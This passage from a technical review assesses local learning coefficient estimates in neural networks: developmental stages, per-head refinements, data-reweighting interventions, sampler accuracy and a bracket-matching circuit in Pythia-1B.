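The evidence for the fall in the LLC is mainly experimental. For a network of this size (1,024 hidden units), Cullen and colleagues' formulas give an LLC of about 81,000 for a typical generalizing solution and at most about 27,000 for memorization, which would imply a rise, not a fall. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorization formula holds the first layer fixed. They also note that a solution with fewer distinct hidden units would have a lower LLC.

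In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, the LLC estimate both rises and falls. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the free energy formula for this setting, then trained a network to steer a mouse to some cheese in a grid. The cheese was most often in the top-left corner. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner by way of the cheese where possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. With each change, regret (the gap between the mouse's reward and the best possible reward) dropped sharply and the LLC estimate rose rapidly.

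In every run, however, the estimate declined gradually during the last phase, while the mouse's behavior stayed about the same. A falling estimate may therefore mean that the network is reorganizing or simplifying how it computes something it has already learned. The collapse of the regression model's layer-normalization weights could partly be such a change, though that model's behavior on large inputs did change.

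### Components that depend on one another

The language model's stages can also be explained without SLT. Some parts of a network are useful only once others exist. For example, induction heads need previous-token heads. Each part then improves slowly at first, quickly once its prerequisites are in place, and slowly again when little is left to learn. One critic of the phase-transition reading argues that this account fully explains the results and makes stronger predictions.

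The argument explains the order of the language model's stages well. It explains LR3 and LR4 less well, since the main known change there is that weights go to zero, and it doesn't predict whether the LLC will rise or fall. The two explanations are compatible, since a new component could both depend on an older one and change the degeneracy of the loss. But if dependencies alone would produce stages, the existence of stages is not much evidence for SLT.

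The same critic expects the behaviors that matter most for safety to be learned through many small changes spread over a large share of the parameters. These might average out to a smooth curve with no plateaus. Hoogland and colleagues partly agree, since they expect only large-scale changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to appear in the LLC of a whole network. Barez and colleagues note a related problem. A sharp change in an overall measure does not imply a sharp change in any one component, so finding when the change happened doesn't identify the components responsible.

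### Estimates for single attention heads

Researchers can use a refined LLC to study smaller parts of the network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used the same two-layer language model but let the sampler perturb only one attention head's parameters. They could also measure the loss on a particular kind of data, such as code.

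The curves for different heads were similar early in training and then separated. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the types they had assigned by studying what the heads do. These types were previous-token heads, induction heads, heads that attend to the current token, and heads that mostly help to predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams tended to have higher estimates, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, had lower ones.

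The two induction heads had almost the same estimate on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code. When Wang and colleagues disabled that head, many of the predictions that worsened most involved punctuation and special characters.

The refined estimates also led them to a circuit that no one had described before. They generated text with a one-layer transformer, which can produce only the simpler multigrams, and estimated each head's LLC on that text. During LM3, the estimates began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer and to rise for heads in the second. This suggested that the first-layer heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to supporting the second layer.

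Two further tests backed this up. In LM4, the second-layer multigram heads began to read more from the first-layer ones. Wang and colleagues also took a second-layer head that matches brackets and replaced its input from the first-layer multigram heads with an average value. By the end of training, this made predictions clearly worse for nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones.

This is better evidence for the method than a match with something already known, because independent tests confirmed what the estimates had first suggested. It may also explain the small fall in the whole model's estimate during LM3, although neither paper establishes that connection. Wang and colleagues claim only that their estimates probably rank the heads correctly, not that the values are accurate, and the quadratic example showed that even a correct ranking is not guaranteed.

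### Does degeneracy cause the changes?

The main paper's title has changed along with its claim about causation. It was *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* in 2024 and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* in a 2025 version. The final version, later that year, replaced "Drives" with "and". Hoogland and colleagues now describe their results as "suggestive evidence" of a link and leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

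*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) moves from observing training to intervening in it. Wang and Murfet used a sampler to perturb the trained language model's parameters and measured how changes in the loss on each token covaried with changes in the overall loss caused by each head. One pattern in these measurements linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit. They then trained models from scratch with the relevant tokens' weight in the loss multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four models for each setting.

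With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of 2 or 4, they formed earlier and scored higher, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. So the data cause the circuit to form, and the sampler can find the data responsible. But the intervention affected degeneracy, if at all, only by changing what the model learned from. Under any theory, it would be unsurprising that a model learns less about repetition when repeated text has no weight.

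A second experiment targeted the LLC more directly. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data also fit a cruder rule, that a string needs only equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. To find out which rule a network had learned, they tested it on strings that had equal numbers of each but were incorrectly nested. Networks trained on the original data had an average accuracy of 0.310 on these strings, since most had learned the cruder rule.

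Wang and Murfet then added training examples chosen to raise the LLC of the nesting solution. The estimate rose as planned, and all 100 retrained networks learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.004. They chose a different set of examples to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the estimates fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. More networks learned to nest, and average accuracy rose to 0.497, but not through the predicted increase in the counting solution's LLC. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not apply to changes of this size.

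In both cases the solution whose LLC fell relative to the other became more common, as expected from SLT. But the new examples also changed the gradients at every step of training, which could have favored one rule for other reasons. To isolate the effect of degeneracy, an experiment would have to vary it without changing the data or the functions the network can learn.

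## Can the estimate be trusted in larger models?

Researchers can compute an LLC estimate for a model with billions of parameters without knowing whether it is close to the true value, and even an accurate estimate might reveal little about the model's mechanisms. The evidence on how much computation the estimate needs is fairly encouraging. The evidence on accuracy comes from networks much simpler than transformers, and the most detailed comparison with a known mechanism in a large model gave mixed results.

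### Computing cost

One estimate typically takes about as much computation as 100 to 10,000 training steps. A sampler step takes about as much work as a training step, since both mainly compute a gradient, and a usable average takes hundreds of sampler steps or more. Each estimate for the two-layer language model took 4,000 sampler steps, with the same batch size as in training. At that rate, an estimate every 100 training steps takes about 40 times as much computation as the training itself. This is why the work on a model with only 3 million parameters took around 200 hours on an A100 GPU.

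Estimating the LLC in larger models is practical mainly because researchers run fewer sampler steps. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* covers Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released checkpoints from training. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran 4 chains of 100 steps, and one estimate took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. At that rate, all 154 released checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours, and the estimates can run in parallel. However, short chains can underestimate the LLC.

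### Tests against exact values

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices, with no nonlinear operations in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so its loss is highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on such networks, with up to about 100 million parameters, because Miki Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC of any perfect solution. But they generated their solutions at random, and Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that a random solution's LLC may be higher than this minimum.

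Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. They used networks of 100,000 to 100 million parameters for solutions that were as degenerate as possible. For less degenerate solutions, they used networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact LLC of these solutions is infeasible to calculate in larger networks.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers, and each could bring the average error close to zero at some step size. With plain SGLD, however, many estimates diverged at the step sizes where the average was accurate. Two adaptive variants did better. One scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, as the optimizer RMSProp does, and the other also keeps a running average of the gradients, as Adam does. Both were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, gave less variable estimates, and more often ranked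 two networks in the correct order. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp variant because it fails obviously when the step size is too large, whereas the Adam variant gets worse gradually.

Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at the less degenerate solutions but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. If a network becomes more degenerate during training, this bias could make its estimated LLC fall more than the true LLC does.

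LLC estimates for large transformers can't be checked against exact values. The general method for finding an exact LLC, called resolution of singularities, changes coordinates near a minimum so that the loss becomes a product of powers. This is intractable for networks of any substantial size unless they have special structure, as deep linear networks do. For single attention heads in a four-layer transformer, Hitchcock and Hoogland could therefore only compare how stable the estimates were. The RMSProp variant of SGLD gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not, but this doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because a biased estimator can also give consistent curves.

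The LLC estimates for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters are only in the hundreds, which is a reason to doubt them. If twice the LLC is the effective number of parameters, a large language model would have only a thousand or so effective parameters, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* itself lists these values as unrealistic. The sampler settings may partly explain the low values. With γ = 300 and nβ = 30, the quadratic formula implies that a direction with curvature 10 makes only half its theoretical contribution, so many gently curved directions would add little to the estimate.

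### Subtracting mini-batch noise

The usual estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, which is a questionable baseline if the checkpoint is not at a minimum. Cai builds on an alternative that Toru Imai proposed in 2019, which uses the variance of the loss:

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var[Lₙ(w)]

The variance-based estimator follows from the same volume law as the usual one. The samples' losses above the minimum have mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the mean by nβ or the variance by (nβ)² gives λ. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so the variance-based estimator needs no baseline.

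In practice, researchers measure the loss on small batches, and the differences between batches add to the variance. The factor (nβ)² magnifies this noise. Cai corrects for it by evaluating several independent batches at the same parameters. Any variation among the results must come from the batches, so Cai uses it to estimate how much noise remains in their average and subtracts that amount from the variance.

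On a toy loss with an LLC of 1/2, the variance-based estimate was 6.83 before correcting for batch noise and 0.58 after. Cai also trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Between epochs 40 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the average uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559 while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228, so batch noise can reverse the apparent direction of a curve. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5 percent of the uncorrected estimate.

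The correction doesn't fix the published transformer curves, because they use average losses, in which batch noise tends to cancel. It also doesn't correct errors in how the sampler moves. A slope in the loss at the checkpoint raises the variance even if the loss has no curvature. The largest models Cai tested the correction on were the digit networks.

### Compression as an indirect check

If many parameter settings give nearly the same loss, we should be able to store the parameters less precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses this idea to check LLC estimates where exact values are unavailable. The researchers rounded every parameter of a Pythia model to a grid of evenly spaced values, choosing the range that did the least damage. They then looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats, since a model that needs a finer grid is less compressible.

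The researchers did this for checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. Models generally needed finer grids as their LLC estimates rose, and a straight line explained at least 98 percent of the variation for each model. But they fitted these lines only to selected ranges of checkpoints, and the relation was not linear outside those ranges. For two of the smallest models, the rounding procedure failed at step 90,000.

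The fit is also less impressive than it looks because both quantities rise during training. Plotting the required grid against the training step gives much the same curves as plotting it against the LLC estimate, so the experiment doesn't show that the estimate predicts compressibility better than the step number does.

With other forms of compression, compressibility was less closely related to the estimate. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as the estimate rose, but for the largest model the relation flattened late in training. When they added noise of the same size to every parameter, the pattern was more complicated, probably because the parameters changed in size during training.

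The paper also proves a theorem about description length. Suppose a sender transmits n data points by first describing a probability distribution and then encoding the data with it. Compared with a code based on the true distribution, some code of this kind needs only

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

extra units of length, plus a bounded term. The theorem therefore gives λ a precise meaning as the cost of describing a solution, in models where counting parameters overstates that cost.

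The result assumes independent data points and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly. Its λ is defined for that distribution, not for a checkpoint partway through training. It doesn't establish that a sampler measures λ correctly, or that rounding parameters achieves this cost. The link to rounding is a separate, informal argument that compares the volume of a grid cell with that of the low-loss region. A cell can have the smaller volume and still extend outside the region if the region is long and thin.

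That argument predicts about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter, where ε is the tolerated rise in loss. At ε = 0.5 this is λ/d, or roughly a ten-millionth of a bit for the largest Pythia model if its LLC is in the hundreds. Even the largest possible LLC, d/2, would give half a bit, while the coarsest grid in the experiment uses two. The formula omits constants that matter at such a large tolerance. The experiment therefore tests whether the two quantities rise together, but not whether the estimates are the right size.

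### A known circuit in a billion-parameter model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether measurements of this kind identify the parts of a model that perform a particular task. They studied all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B on the task of closing nested brackets correctly, which requires tracking which brackets are still open. The model has 144 components, made up of 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks.

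They first identified the components responsible, without using the LLC. They set each component's output to zero to see how much the predictions changed, then restored components to a disabled model until most of its ability returned. These and other tests identified a circuit of 26 components. To check it, they removed the part of the internal vectors that seemed to record which brackets were open. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, whereas removing random parts of the same size left it at around 60 percent.

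For the other side of the comparison, Ji and colleagues used the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. If the parameters move by a small vector u, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new predictions is about ½uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher matrix. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The trace of F adds up this sensitivity over all directions. Each checkpoint is an exact minimum of the divergence, because the divergence is measured from the checkpoint's own predictions instead of real data. This removes the problem of slopes.

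### How far do the samples stray?

Ji and colleagues also ran ordinary SGLD on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints. They used the standard software's localization strength of γ = 100, and defined a region in which the predictions and accuracy stay almost unchanged. After 160 steps, the chains had moved the weights by about three times their typical size with the smaller step size and seven times with the larger. No chain ended inside the region, and most estimates were negative.

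The cause is the sampler's noise, which over 160 steps adds up to more than the size of the weights. Keeping the displacement to 5 percent of a typical weight would require γ, the strength of the pull toward the checkpoint, to be about 700,000. At that strength, the samples follow only the Gaussian prior that the pull creates. The estimate then measures how much random noise of a fixed size raises the loss, which depends almost entirely on the Fisher trace.

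This raises doubts about the earlier Pythia estimates. In a flat direction, the eventual displacement is proportional to 1/√γ, so the γ of 300 in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* would allow a displacement of about 2.4 times the size of a typical weight. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and the paper's short chains and adaptive sampler may not have moved the weights that far.

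When samples stray too far from the checkpoint, the estimate can produce a curve that looks meaningful but mostly mirrors the loss. In a separate set of runs with much weaker localization, sampling raised the full model's loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 of random guessing. If the loss after sampling is about the same at every checkpoint, the estimate is roughly a constant minus the checkpoint's own loss. Across all 154 checkpoints, the correlation between the estimate and the negative of the loss was 0.99. The correlation was much weaker after step 2,000, so this explanation mainly covers the large early rise in the estimate.

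To stay local, Ji and colleagues drew small random displacements directly and kept only those inside the region. For the smaller displacements, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, differing from its Fisher approximation by about 0.04 percent. This undercuts a main argument for the LLC, that it captures degeneracy that measures of curvature miss, because the loss in these components had almost no structure beyond curvature at this scale.

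The estimate also did not settle on a value when Ji and colleagues calculated it from the Fisher matrix over a wide range of settings. It grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in nβ/γ up to a million, and faster after that. In the quadratic formula, a direction begins to count once its curvature exceeds γ/nβ. If a clear gap separated the curvatures of constrained and free directions, the estimate would include all the constrained directions at a high enough inverse temperature and then level off at the LLC. But the model's curvatures formed a continuous range, so the estimate could not be taken as the LLC at any temperature.

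### Did the measurements follow the circuit?

Ji and colleagues compared their measurements with each component's causal effect, which is how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. The correlations over training in this table are medians across components, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

| What they compared | Rank correlation |
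|---|---|
| LLC estimate and causal effect at the final checkpoint, bracket strings | 0.64 |
| The same, brackets in natural text | 0.16 |
| Changes in a component's Fisher trace and in its own effect | 0.51 |
| Changes in its Fisher trace and in the median effect of all components | 0.50 |
| Changes in its Fisher trace and in a random other component's effect | 0.26 |
| Changes in the high-nβ estimate and in the component's own effect | 0.40 |
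| The same, circuit components only | 0.09 |

At the end of training, components with higher LLC estimates tended to matter more for closing brackets. But the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (a correlation of 0.997), so the LLC added nothing beyond this simpler measure. On natural text the relation nearly disappeared, although that test had only 177 closing brackets, and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for natural text.

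The correlations also depend on how the noise is scaled. When the researchers perturbed all parameters equally instead of in proportion to their typical size, the correlations rose from 0.64 to 0.86 for bracket strings and from 0.16 to 0.56 for natural text, though this test also changed the overall size of the perturbations. The theoretical LLC would be the same in either case.

A component's Fisher trace followed the median effect of all components almost as closely as its own effect, so most of the 0.51 correlation over training reflects a trend across the whole model. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that geometry and function develop together, and it can't be used to identify which component is changing. The estimate at high nβ was more specific to each component, but it hardly followed the growth of the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component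 becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't change the number of constrained directions.

A change in a component's measurement may originate elsewhere in the network. The Fisher traces rose late in training, and Ji and colleagues combined parts of the network from different checkpoints to find out why. The rise came mostly from changes in what earlier layers passed on, while changes in the components' own weights would have lowered the traces.

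These results all come from one model and one artificial task, which the model had only partly learned. At the end of training, its top prediction was the right closing bracket 59.5 percent of the time. Ji and colleagues repeated their main measurements on a second set of bracket strings and got similar results, but other models and tasks could behave differently.

The same kind of sampling can still be useful when it doesn't produce a reliable LLC. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, to find training examples that taught the model to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. After they reweighted the data and retrained, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on comparisons where the worse answer had the showier style, but fell by 14 points where the better answer did. This method uses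 correlations between losses across the samples, so its success is not evidence that LLC estimates are accurate.

### Stages in larger models

No published work appears to use plateaus in the LLC estimate to divide a billion-parameter model's training into stages. The Pythia curves show no obvious stages. For models above 70 million parameters, the estimate rose smoothly over the checkpoints covered in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, but these start at step 2,000, so any earlier stages would be missing.

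The curve for a single component can rise or fall depending on how perturbations are scaled. In one early feed-forward block of Pythia-1B, the Fisher trace fell from 2.80 to 0.51 over training when Ji and colleagues scaled perturbations by the weights' final size, but rose from 0.13 to 0.51 when they used the weights' size at each checkpoint. Anyone who divides such a curve into stages would first have to justify the choice of scaling, since the boundaries could depend on it.
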